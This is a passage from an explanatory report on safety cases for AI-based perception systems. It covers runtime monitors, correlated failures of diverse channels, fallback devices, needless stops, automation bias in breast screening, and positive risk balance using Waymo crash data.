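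Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace gave the system three conventional ways of estimating its position: satellite navigation, an edge detector that looks for the centreline, and an inertial sensor that measures acceleration. A selector uses the estimate with the smallest expected error, and a manager commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary halts. The monitors can be less accurate than the network and still be useful, because they only have to detect that the aircraft is about to leave the runway. To provoke failures, the team trained a network on morning images alone and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in example runs, but the team did not measure a failure rate.

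In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) trained the monitor on 500 simulated runs. It was a decision tree, a series of simple questions about conditions such as the weather. The first version's inputs were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow interfered with the network. The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where skid marks covered the centreline. After the team added skid marks to the inputs, the monitor switched control there to a simulated human pilot, who steered the aircraft back.

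The first monitor lacked the information to predict the skid-mark failures, and the team discovered this only because the aircraft left the runway in simulation. The second monitor also has a practical problem, because an aircraft would probably need a camera to find skid marks, and Torfah and colleagues sensibly advise against giving a monitor the images that the network uses.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, provide figures for a monitor that checks neuron activity inside the network. They looked for patterns of activity that accompany position errors of more than 1 metre or heading errors of more than 5 degrees. When one appears, the system discards the image and takes another. It aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections. The team sorted positions into five bands and headings into three, and measured how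 often the network chose the correct band.

| | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Images accepted | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Correct position | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Chance of turning too far within two steering decisions | about 1.0% | about 0.4% |

The last row follows from the error probabilities and steering rules that Păsăreanu and colleagues publish, for an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The aircraft usually turns too far by turning right by mistake, then turning right again because the network misclassifies its heading as left. The guard reduces the probability of that second error from 10.7 to 4.8 percent.

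This is a real improvement, but much smaller than a safety case for the site vehicle would need. The guard rejected 34 percent of the images with a wrong heading (1,143 of 3,333), while the site vehicle needs a safeguard that catches 99 percent of the misses. The guard also rejected 11 percent of the images with a correct heading.

This calculation, like Pai's for No Entry signs, treats successive images as independent, so the real chance of turning too far may be higher. It also underestimates how often aborts would happen. If the guard had an independent 17.9 percent chance of rejecting each image, it would reject five in a row about twice in 10,000 attempts, but in bad light it might reject every image.

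### The site vehicle's stopping device

Suppose the operator fits the site vehicle with a stopping device, a laser scanner wired directly to the brakes. The rate of harmful events is now

encounters per hour × P(detector misses) × P(device fails, given that the detector misses).

The vehicle meets a person once per 100 hours, and the detector misses one person in 100. If the device fails on one demand in 100, independently of the detector, harmful events occur at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which just meets the limit. The device is needed only about once in 10,000 hours, or five years of normal work, so the low-demand scale of IEC 61508 applies. Conventional safety equipment can achieve a failure probability of 10⁻², which lies on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

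If the device failed in one in ten of the cases that the detector misses, the rate would rise to 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the limit, and a fleet of ten vehicles would hit someone every five years instead of every 50. This could easily happen, because the detector has most trouble with people crouching in dark clothing, and a laser beam at waist height would pass over them.

An ordinary test of the device would not reveal the problem. In 100,000 encounters, the detector misses 1,000 people. The device could fail in 100 of these cases and in 900 of the other 99,000, for an overall failure rate of 1 percent, but the limit allows both to fail in only ten encounters. The operator therefore has to test the device on people the detector has missed, or argue from the physics of the two sensors that they don't share weaknesses.

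### Why diverse channels fail together

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs did not fail independently, as engineers had hoped they would. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from the same specification, and each version went through a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and the rest were right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests, far more often than independence would predict, and in two of those tests eight versions failed together.

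Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 how this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both versions fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result if the versions fail independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two versions developed in the same way can be expected to do worse than they would if their failures were independent.

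For example, suppose each of two channels misses 90 percent of the hardest 1 percent of cases and 0.1 percent of the rest, and that the channels fail independently within each group. Each channel then misses about 1 percent of all cases. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would miss about 0.01 percent. But both miss 81 percent of the hardest cases, so they fail together on about 0.81 percent of all cases, or 81 times as many. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the failure rate by less than a fifth. The whole excess arises because the same cases are hard for both channels.

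Lighting has this effect on TaxiNet. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error counts for bright and dark conditions. In an excerpt covering four combinations of position and heading, the network misread 9 percent of bright images and 56 percent of dark ones when the aircraft had no position or heading error. If a second network had the same error rates and half of all images were dark, both networks would be wrong on about 16 percent of images, even if lighting were the only thing linking their errors. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 11 percent.

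Besides struggling with the same hard inputs, modern neural networks may make the same errors because developers often use the same public datasets and similar designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different architectures and came from different companies. The models were answering text questions, so these results can't be used to estimate how often two pedestrian detectors would fail together. They do suggest a risk in designs that treat disagreement between two networks as the sign of an error, as Salay and colleagues proposed for cars, because this check misses an error when both networks make it.

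Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to channels that developers build by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If cases that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose the hardest 1 percent of cases for a camera are dark scenes, and the hardest 1 percent for a laser scanner are different scenes, in fog. With the same miss rates as before, the joint failure probability is about 0.00002, a fifth of the figure under independence. Dark fog would be hard for both, and if it made up even one case in 1,000, it would add about 0.0008 to the joint failure probability.

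A safety case that relies on two different channels needs to show which cases each one is likely to get wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues give an example in which two detectors with separate cameras each detect 85 percent of vehicles. They claim that both miss the same vehicle only about 2 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15), and support this with a test analysis showing that the failures are independent. If the failures were fully correlated, both detectors would miss the same 15 percent of vehicles. They recommend using different types of input data and different computers, or accepting some dependence and including it in the calculation.

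### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), they consider a complex channel A and a channel B so simple that it may contain no faults at all. They show that

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is not perfect).

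A perfect channel never fails on any demand it will meet in service, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Whether B is perfect depends on how engineers built it and does not change from one demand to the next. A difficult demand can make two ordinary channels fail together, but it can't make A's failure coincide more often with B's imperfection. The bound also covers the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

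If the site vehicle's detector misses one person in 100 and the operator is 99 percent confident that the stopping device is perfect, the probability of failing to stop is at most 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴ per encounter, which meets the limit. At 90 percent confidence, the bound is ten times too high. The result depends on several conditions:

- Channel B must be simple enough for perfection to be plausible. A short program that compares a distance with a threshold might qualify, especially if engineers have proved it correct. A neural network would not.
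- Perfection concerns mistakes in design. The scanner and the brakes can also break, and the safety case has to add the probability of that separately.
- The assessor's doubts about A and B must not be linked. If both channels rely on the same hazard analysis, a mistake in it could make A unreliable and B imperfect at once.

Littlewood and Rushby account for linked doubts by adding to the product a probability C that the assumptions behind both channels are wrong. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the site survey missed a place where workers climb down into the vehicle's path, the bound rises from 10⁻⁴ to about 1.1 × 10⁻³, eleven times the limit. The shared doubt makes up nearly all of that bound, so further work on either channel alone would hardly help.

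The bound is also an average over the assessor's uncertainty, so it does not mean that each vehicle reliably achieves 10⁻⁴. A fault in the device's design would affect every vehicle in the fleet, and the 99 percent confidence leaves a 1 percent chance that all of them fail to stop in up to one encounter in 100. A regulator might reasonably ask about that worst case as well as the average.

### A monitor for silent failures

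*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tests a monitor called FAME on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. FAME looks for silent failures, which are wrong outputs that come with no error message, by comparing the detector's output with a formal rule that engineers write in advance. The rule in this test required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 percent of frames. A tool turned the rule into a small program that used less than 0.1 percent as much computing time as the detector's network.

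The test had 200 scenarios. In 100 ordinary ones, the monitor raised no false alarms, which puts the false-alarm rate below 3.6 percent per scenario at 95 percent confidence. The other 100 contained rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of these, and the monitor detected 29 of the failures, or 93.5 percent. In one scenario, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared.

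With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 79 and 99 percent. Even at the measured rate, such a monitor would not be enough for the site vehicle. It would let through 6.5 percent of the detector's misses, causing 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour, more than six times the limit. This assumes that the vehicle stops safely after every alarm, which the reported tests did not measure.

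In the two failures that FAME missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the rule and propose a second rule that the detector must not label a true pedestrian as a statue. The new rule would be useful in a simulator, where the identity of each object is known. On a road, the monitor would need a second sensor to establish that the object was a pedestrian. FAME's original rule can catch a detected person flickering or vanishing, but not a person whom the detector never reports.

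Yang and Wang also suggest that the monitor could ease certification under ISO 26262, which grades automotive requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. They propose splitting an ASIL D function between a complex network and a monitor verified to ASIL B. But under the standard, an ASIL B monitor is enough only if the network also meets ASIL B and the two are sufficiently independent. If the network cannot meet any ASIL grade, the monitor has to meet ASIL D on its own. It would also be difficult to show that the monitor is independent if its only input is the network's output.

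### Late alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor must raise its alarm early enough for the system to respond. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop. If it can first detect a pedestrian at 30 metres, the monitor must raise the alarm and the brakes must engage within the remaining 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds. A rule that counts missed frames over one second would use most of that time. A shorter period gives an earlier alarm but makes the monitor more sensitive to harmless flickers in detection, and needless braking can hurt people. Bloomfield and colleagues list guards that sometimes take too long among the main reasons to doubt a monitor argument, and recommend simplifying the checks.

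The fallback may also have failed long before anyone needs it. Suppose hardware faults disable the site vehicle's stopping device at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the operator tests the device once a year, after 2,000 hours of use. On average, a fault goes undetected for half that time, so the device is unavailable for 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 = 1 percent of the time. This uses up the device's entire allowance of one failure per 100 demands, even if its design is perfect. Testing it at the start of every eight-hour shift would reduce the figure to 0.004 percent.

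Stopping is a good fallback on a building site, but not everywhere. A taxiing aircraft that halts on a runway may block one that is about to land, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. People can take over in some systems, but Rueß and Burton point out that emergency braking has to happen faster than a human can react.

Where stopping is unsafe, the system needs to be fail-operational, meaning it keeps working after a fault. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels, each able to drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors and computer and stands by while the main channel drives. If something fails, the car can continue in one of three fallback modes. Monitors can fail too, so *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) uses several layers of different monitors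 so that the car can keep operating when one is faulty.

A fallback channel of this kind can be much less reliable than the main one, because it drives only briefly. If it would crash once per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving, a 30-second drive to the hard shoulder has about an 8 in a million chance of ending in a crash. With one handover per 100 hours, that would add about 8 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour. However, handovers do not happen at random. If most of them happen in heavy rain, and poor sensing there makes the fallback 100 times more likely to crash, the added rate approaches 10⁻⁵ crashes per hour. The fallback then has to perceive the road well in the same conditions that caused the main channel to hand over, and engineers cannot verify it as they would a simple braking rule.

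## Failures that the automation itself introduces

The site vehicle's stopping device protects workers the detector misses. But the device and the detector can also injure people who would have been safe with a human driver. A fault tree whose top event is "the vehicle fails to stop for a person" omits these injuries.

The automation itself can introduce failures in four main ways. The vehicle may do something no driver would do, such as swerving into a trench because the detector misclassifies a puddle as an obstacle. It may brake hard for no reason and throw its load onto someone walking behind. Workers who have watched it stop a hundred times may step out in front of it without looking. Finally, a faulty software update may cause all ten vehicles to make the same mistake on the same morning.

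### Adding the new hazards to the analysis

Accident records are a poor guide to the hazards that automation introduces, because human drivers seldom cause them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the system's commands instead. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how STPA models sensors, controllers, human operators and surroundings together. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to give it, when it would be dangerous to omit it, and what would happen if it came at the wrong time or lasted too long. Asking when the command "brake" would be dangerous leads the analyst directly to the hazard of a needless stop.

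For the site vehicle, the analysis could add these events:

| Source of harm | Event to add | Evidence the safety case needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | The vehicle steers off a clear route | Rate per hour, and a steering check that does not rely on the detector |
| Needless intervention | The vehicle brakes hard with nobody in its path | Rate of needless stops, and the share that hurt someone |
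| Changed human behaviour | Workers or supervisors count on the vehicle to stop | Tests of the people and the vehicle together |
| Shared fault | An update makes every vehicle miss the same people | A limit on harm from the whole fleet |

Wrong actions need an hourly limit because they can happen at any moment, whether or not anyone is nearby. If the path planner issues ten commands a second, it issues 36,000 an hour. To keep this hazard within 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour, at most one command in 36 billion may hurt someone. No test could show that the planner alone meets this limit, so the safety case has to rely on a monitor that rejects dangerous steering commands.

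### Needless stops

Suppose the site vehicle stops needlessly once per 10 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 hurts someone. The resulting rate is

10⁻¹ stops per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour,

which is ten times the limit. A fleet of ten vehicles would injure someone this way about every five years.

The operator would have trouble measuring the second factor, the share of needless stops that hurt someone. The fleet makes about 2,000 needless stops a year, so showing with 95 percent confidence that at most one in 10,000 hurts someone would take about 15 years, or 30,000 stops, without an injury. Showing that the share is at most one in 100,000, which would bring the hazard within its limit, would take about 150 years.

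The limit may also be too strict for this hazard. The operator derived it from a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by assuming that one harmful event in ten is fatal. If needless stops mostly cause bruises and only one injury in 1,000 is fatal, they cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of what the operator allows. The operator could then propose a separate, looser limit for minor injuries, but would need evidence of how severe the injuries are.

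The simplest way to reduce needless stops is to raise the confidence required for the detector to report a person, but the detector then misses more people. The table shows three invented settings, assuming a stopping device that catches 99 of every 100 people the detector misses.

| Confidence threshold | People missed | Needless stops | Harm from misses, per hour | Harm from needless stops, per hour |
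|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 in 100 | One per 100 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Middle | 1 in 100 | One per 10 hours | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Low | 3 in 1,000 | One per hour | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |

No setting meets both limits. A developer who looked only at missed people would choose the low threshold, which causes the most total harm. The high threshold causes the least, but three times as many workers are hit as the limit allows. The operator could keep the middle setting and make each stop less dangerous, for example by securing the load, braking gently for distant objects and keeping people from walking close behind. If these measures prevented nine injuries in ten, both hazards would just meet their limits.

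Adding a safeguard increases the number of needless stops. If dust triggers the stopping device's laser scanner once every 20 hours, and either the scanner or the detector can stop the vehicle, needless stops rise to three every 20 hours. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of them, but the vehicle would then fail to stop for people whom only one sensor detects.

In cars, needless emergency braking can also make people fall inside the vehicle, as Betschinske and colleagues note.

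### Driver assistance with a low safety rating

Developers can overlook such hazards because of how ISO 26262 grades them. The standard rates how severe the injury could be (severity, S), how often the car is in a situation where it could happen (exposure, E), and how easily the people involved could avoid it (controllability, C). Together, these ratings determine the ASIL. The lowest combinations are rated "quality management" (QM) instead of receiving an ASIL, and require only ordinary quality control. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, argued in February 2026 that AI components rated QM still need a full hazard analysis.

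One example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they keep watching the road. Perception software judges whether the car is on a permitted road. If the car is on an ordinary road next to a motorway, the software may wrongly judge that it is on the motorway and offer the feature. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

Abbaspour and colleagues rate this as S2 (severe injuries that the victims probably survive), E2 (low exposure) and C2 (normally controllable), which gives QM. ISO 21448 leads to a different conclusion because it covers any hazard that could injure someone and that people cannot generally control. It does not consider exposure at this stage, so developers must still assess the remaining risk even when exposure is low.

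Even under ISO 26262, the QM rating is sensitive to its assumptions. The same hazard would be ASIL B with high exposure, and ASIL A even with low exposure if drivers could rarely correct the car in time. The analysis treats the hazard as irrelevant to safety because the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is allowed. But the car has just offered the driver the feature, and drivers may not know exactly where it is allowed.

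This is a good argument for doing the analysis, but it does not establish that the feature is dangerous. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that its risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, then derive requirements to reduce it. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also produce a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, a 1 percent error rate would mean 1,800 mistakes in ten hours. At 100 km/h, even one mistake in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, 1,000 times their example target of 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre. The safety case would therefore have to show that at most one mistake in 1,000 leads to such an event.

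Another requirement would introduce a hazard. If the software detects that its position estimate has drifted by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car must alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. Abbaspour and colleagues also require the software to cope with satellite positioning errors of 5 metres, so ordinary errors might trigger the slowdown. A car travelling at 10 km/h on a motorway is in serious danger of being hit from behind. Abbaspour and colleagues present the requirements only as a proof of concept, but a hazard analysis also has to cover the hazards that safety measures create.

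### Can a person catch the error?

The low rating for hands-off driving depends on the driver being ready to correct the car. Many safety cases contain a similar claim. For instance, the site operator might replace the stopping device with a supervisor who watches the camera images and can press a stop button.

Like the device, the supervisor would have to catch 99 of every 100 people the detector misses. But someone watching one vehicle full-time would be needed only about once in five years, and so would get almost no practice at noticing a miss. In the same period, the vehicle would make about 1,000 needless stops, and the supervisor would reasonably conclude that it is too cautious.

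The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony of supervising cars that need constant supervision can lead to attention fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Remote staff who help driverless cars out of difficult situations are another human safeguard. US Senator Markey (2026) investigated these operations and found that companies' standards and qualifications for such staff vary widely.

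Studies of breast screening have measured in detail how people work with an imperfect aid. In a British trial, 50 professionals who read breast X-rays each assessed 180 cases with and without R2 ImageChecker, a program that marks areas that may contain cancer. The reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. On average, the program made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers found or how many healthy women they recalled.

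*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) then examined what happened when the program was wrong. The study used 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and the program had missed 20 of the cancers. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers later saw them without the marks.

| Cancers in the test | Recalled with the program | Recalled without it |
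|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No marks at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

The largest difference was for cancers without any marks. Because the program marked so many healthy areas, a case with no marks may have seemed reassuring. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either searched these images less carefully or noticed something suspicious and then dismissed it. The program was missing far more cancers than before, but of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the usual proportion, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

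The comparison has weaknesses. Readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and those with the program did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers, although that difference could be due to chance. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women (10 percent compared with 14 percent), so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays, but when those are excluded, the readers with the program still found fewer cancers (61 percent compared with 73 percent).

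For a safety case, the important quantity is the chance that the person misses what the machine has missed, so *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi) treats the reader and the program as a single system. In the 2004 test, readers without the program missed 32 percent of all cancers, but about 43 percent of the 20 that the program had missed. The rate rose because some cancers are hard for both to detect, and shared difficulty of this kind also makes two neural networks fail together. Readers who used the program missed about 61 percent of those 20 cancers, and automation bias may explain much of the further increase. An assessor who used the 32 percent figure would underestimate the rate of joint misses by about half.

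Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the original trial to see whether its average hid opposite effects. They called a cancer difficult if at least half the readers missed it without the program. They ranked each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled. With the program, the 44 lower-ranked readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easy cancers, while the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones. That is about 32 more correct decisions by the first group and 13 more misses by the second. The program correctly marked 37 of the easy cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

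These results are exploratory because Povyakalo and colleagues chose the group boundaries after looking at the data. Some of the six best readers may also have been lucky in the session without the program and would have done worse the next time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck is unlikely to explain the result, because a reader's rank was not significantly related to the share of cancers they found. This is weak evidence, though, because the relationship only narrowly missed significance.

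Patient Care, a website for clinicians, reports a similar pattern in another study. Doctors found 37.4 percent of the cancers the software had not marked when they worked without it, and 30.1 percent when they worked with it. For marked cancers, the figures were nearly equal (82.7 and 83.1 percent). A later experiment, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, avoids the main weakness of the 2004 comparison. Researchers randomly assigned participants to groups whose aid was right in 33, 66 or 83 percent of trials. They told only some of these groups how accurate the aid was, and gave a control group no aid. The site operator could test supervisors in the same way, using staged encounters in which the detector misses the person.

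### Loss of skill

Working with an aid may also affect how well people perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. There were 1,443 such examinations in total. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

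The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. For example, the patients whom doctors examined without AI after the centres introduced it may have differed from earlier patients. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but other differences could remain. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a study by Okumura and colleagues as evidence that doctors learn from such systems. Whether doctors lose skill remains an open question, but a safety case can't assume that a person who takes over from a failed system will perform as well as before the system was introduced. The operator should test people without the aid from time to time, especially if they are the fallback.

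### A trial of the whole system

An aid can do more good than harm even if it causes automation bias and loss of skill. The strongest recent evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

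*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening with AI also found a significantly larger share of cancers than the control group's 73.8 percent. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5 percent, so the additional detections did not bring more false alarms.

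ecancer describes the result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. But the trial established only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The trial is nevertheless much better evidence for a safety case than the AI's accuracy alone. It compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not, so the measured benefit already accounts for any new errors, including those from automation bias. That benefit was measured only for this AI, this way of dividing the work and radiologists with this much experience of it. The overall result also doesn't show whether some women did worse with AI. *Computer Aided Detection*, by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, argues that designers have to weigh the gain for some patients against the harm to others.

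### One fault in every vehicle

Ten human drivers on a building site have different weaknesses. Ten vehicles with the same software share theirs. Suppose an update makes the detector miss everyone in a new type of rain jacket, which half the workers wear. If the stopping device still catches 99 in 100 of these people, each vehicle causes

10⁻² encounters per hour × 0.5 × 10⁻² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour,

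which is 50 times the limit. The fleet would hit someone about once a year.

An average can make this risk look acceptable. If one update in 100 contained such a fault, the average harm from it would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, half the limit. But all of that harm would come from the one faulty update, which would make the whole fleet dangerous at once. A separate limit for the fleet would make this visible. The operator could also reduce the risk by installing each update on one vehicle first.

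Simultaneous failures can also do more damage than the same number spread over time. An ambulance can probably get around one stopped car, but may not get past ten.

Driverless cars in American cities seem to share a weakness in handling emergency scenes. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, wrote to their developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the problem a functional insufficiency, the ISO 21448 term for a design limitation.

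The letter does not give the number of incidents or name a company, so it can't establish that a single fault caused them. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) treats Waymo as the main target and reports that it has driverless operations in 11 US cities. If its cars in those cities use the same software, a failure to recognise flares in one city would probably recur in the others.

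### Positive risk balance

Under positive risk balance, a system may cause some new harm if it prevents more. Suppose human drivers on the building site hurt someone 3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. At the middle threshold, the automated vehicle causes 10⁻⁶ harmful events per hour by missing people and 10⁻⁵ by stopping needlessly. The total of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ is 63 percent below the human rate, so the balance is positive, even though needless stops exceed their own limit tenfold and cause most of the remaining injuries.

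When automation only assists a driver, the harm it causes is weighed against the harm it prevents. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the limit on needless emergency braking in ISO 21448 this way, but point out that the brake can't prevent all the rear-end collisions on which the limit is based. Suppose it prevents 60 out of 100 and also brakes needlessly 100 times, as the limit allows. It then reduces harm overall only if fewer than 60 of the needless stops lead to an equally serious collision. Betschinske and colleagues suggest an additional factor to correct for the collisions the brake doesn't prevent.

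Waymo's crash record is an unusually detailed test of positive risk balance. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for IIHS, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, which human drivers often don't report, so the study used the description of each incident to select those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower.

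If the crashes were independent, the true reduction could lie between about 60 and 76 percent, allowing for chance alone. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, according to IIHS. Waymo had itself calculated a similar reduction, 79 percent, from 56.7 million miles (Claims Journal, 2026).

The study also contains some evidence about needless braking. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The smaller second reduction could mean that some of Waymo's braking surprises the drivers behind. But if needless braking caused many collisions, Waymo's cars would probably have been hit from behind more often than human drivers were.

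The comparison's limitations don't all favour Waymo. IIHS estimates that about half of all human crashes go unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so their crashes have fewer potential victims. It also notes that the cars did not use freeways, where 22 percent of human crashes happen. If freeways carry more than 22 percent of human mileage, leaving them out would raise the human crash rate and Waymo's advantage, while a smaller share would lower both.

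The crash study is compatible with NHTSA's warning, because a patient's death after a driverless car delays an ambulance would not appear in the data as a crash. Over 50 million miles, Waymo had about 140 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had at their average rate. Delays to emergency services would have to be frequent or severe to cancel out that benefit, and NHTSA's letter contains no figures that show whether they are. The study also ends in 2024, while the letter refers to the months before July 2026. A safety case should therefore treat obstruction of emergency services as a separate hazard with its own limit. Streetsblog, a transport news site, has published a proposal that manufacturers identify situations in which emergency directions override normal driving rules, then demonstrate what the car does in each.

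### New victims, baselines and rare disasters

One objection to positive risk balance is that the people automation harms are often not the people it saves. A worker injured by a needless stop gains nothing from the collisions the vehicle prevents elsewhere. Jonathan Adkins makes the opposing case in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, published by the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents American state road safety offices. Adkins, its chief executive, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right that keeping human drivers would also harm people. But this justifies accepting some new harm only if reducing it further is impracticable. For example, a site operator who could prevent nine in ten injuries from needless stops by securing the load cannot justify leaving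 it loose by pointing to the collisions the vehicle prevents.

In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Families for Safe Streets, an organisation of crash victims and their relatives, proposes a stricter rule that driverless cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never less safe in any conditions in which they operate. Measured by crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo was about three times safer. In Austin, its crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, but it had driven too little there for a firm conclusion. The second part of the rule would stop a developer from offsetting dangerous driving in one place with safe driving elsewhere. Compliance would be hard to demonstrate, because dividing the mileage by city, weather and time of day leaves little data for each combination.

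The choice of human baseline can change the result too. The average human crash rate includes drunk and drowsy drivers, while British law compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers. If impaired drivers caused a third of human crashes and drove very few of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 2.7 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 68 to 53 percent. In medicine, the baseline depends on local practice. MASAI compared AI-supported screening with two radiologists reading each mammogram, so a clinic that normally uses one radiologist would need a different comparison. An operator should choose the baseline before seeing the results and explain why it represents what would happen without the automation.

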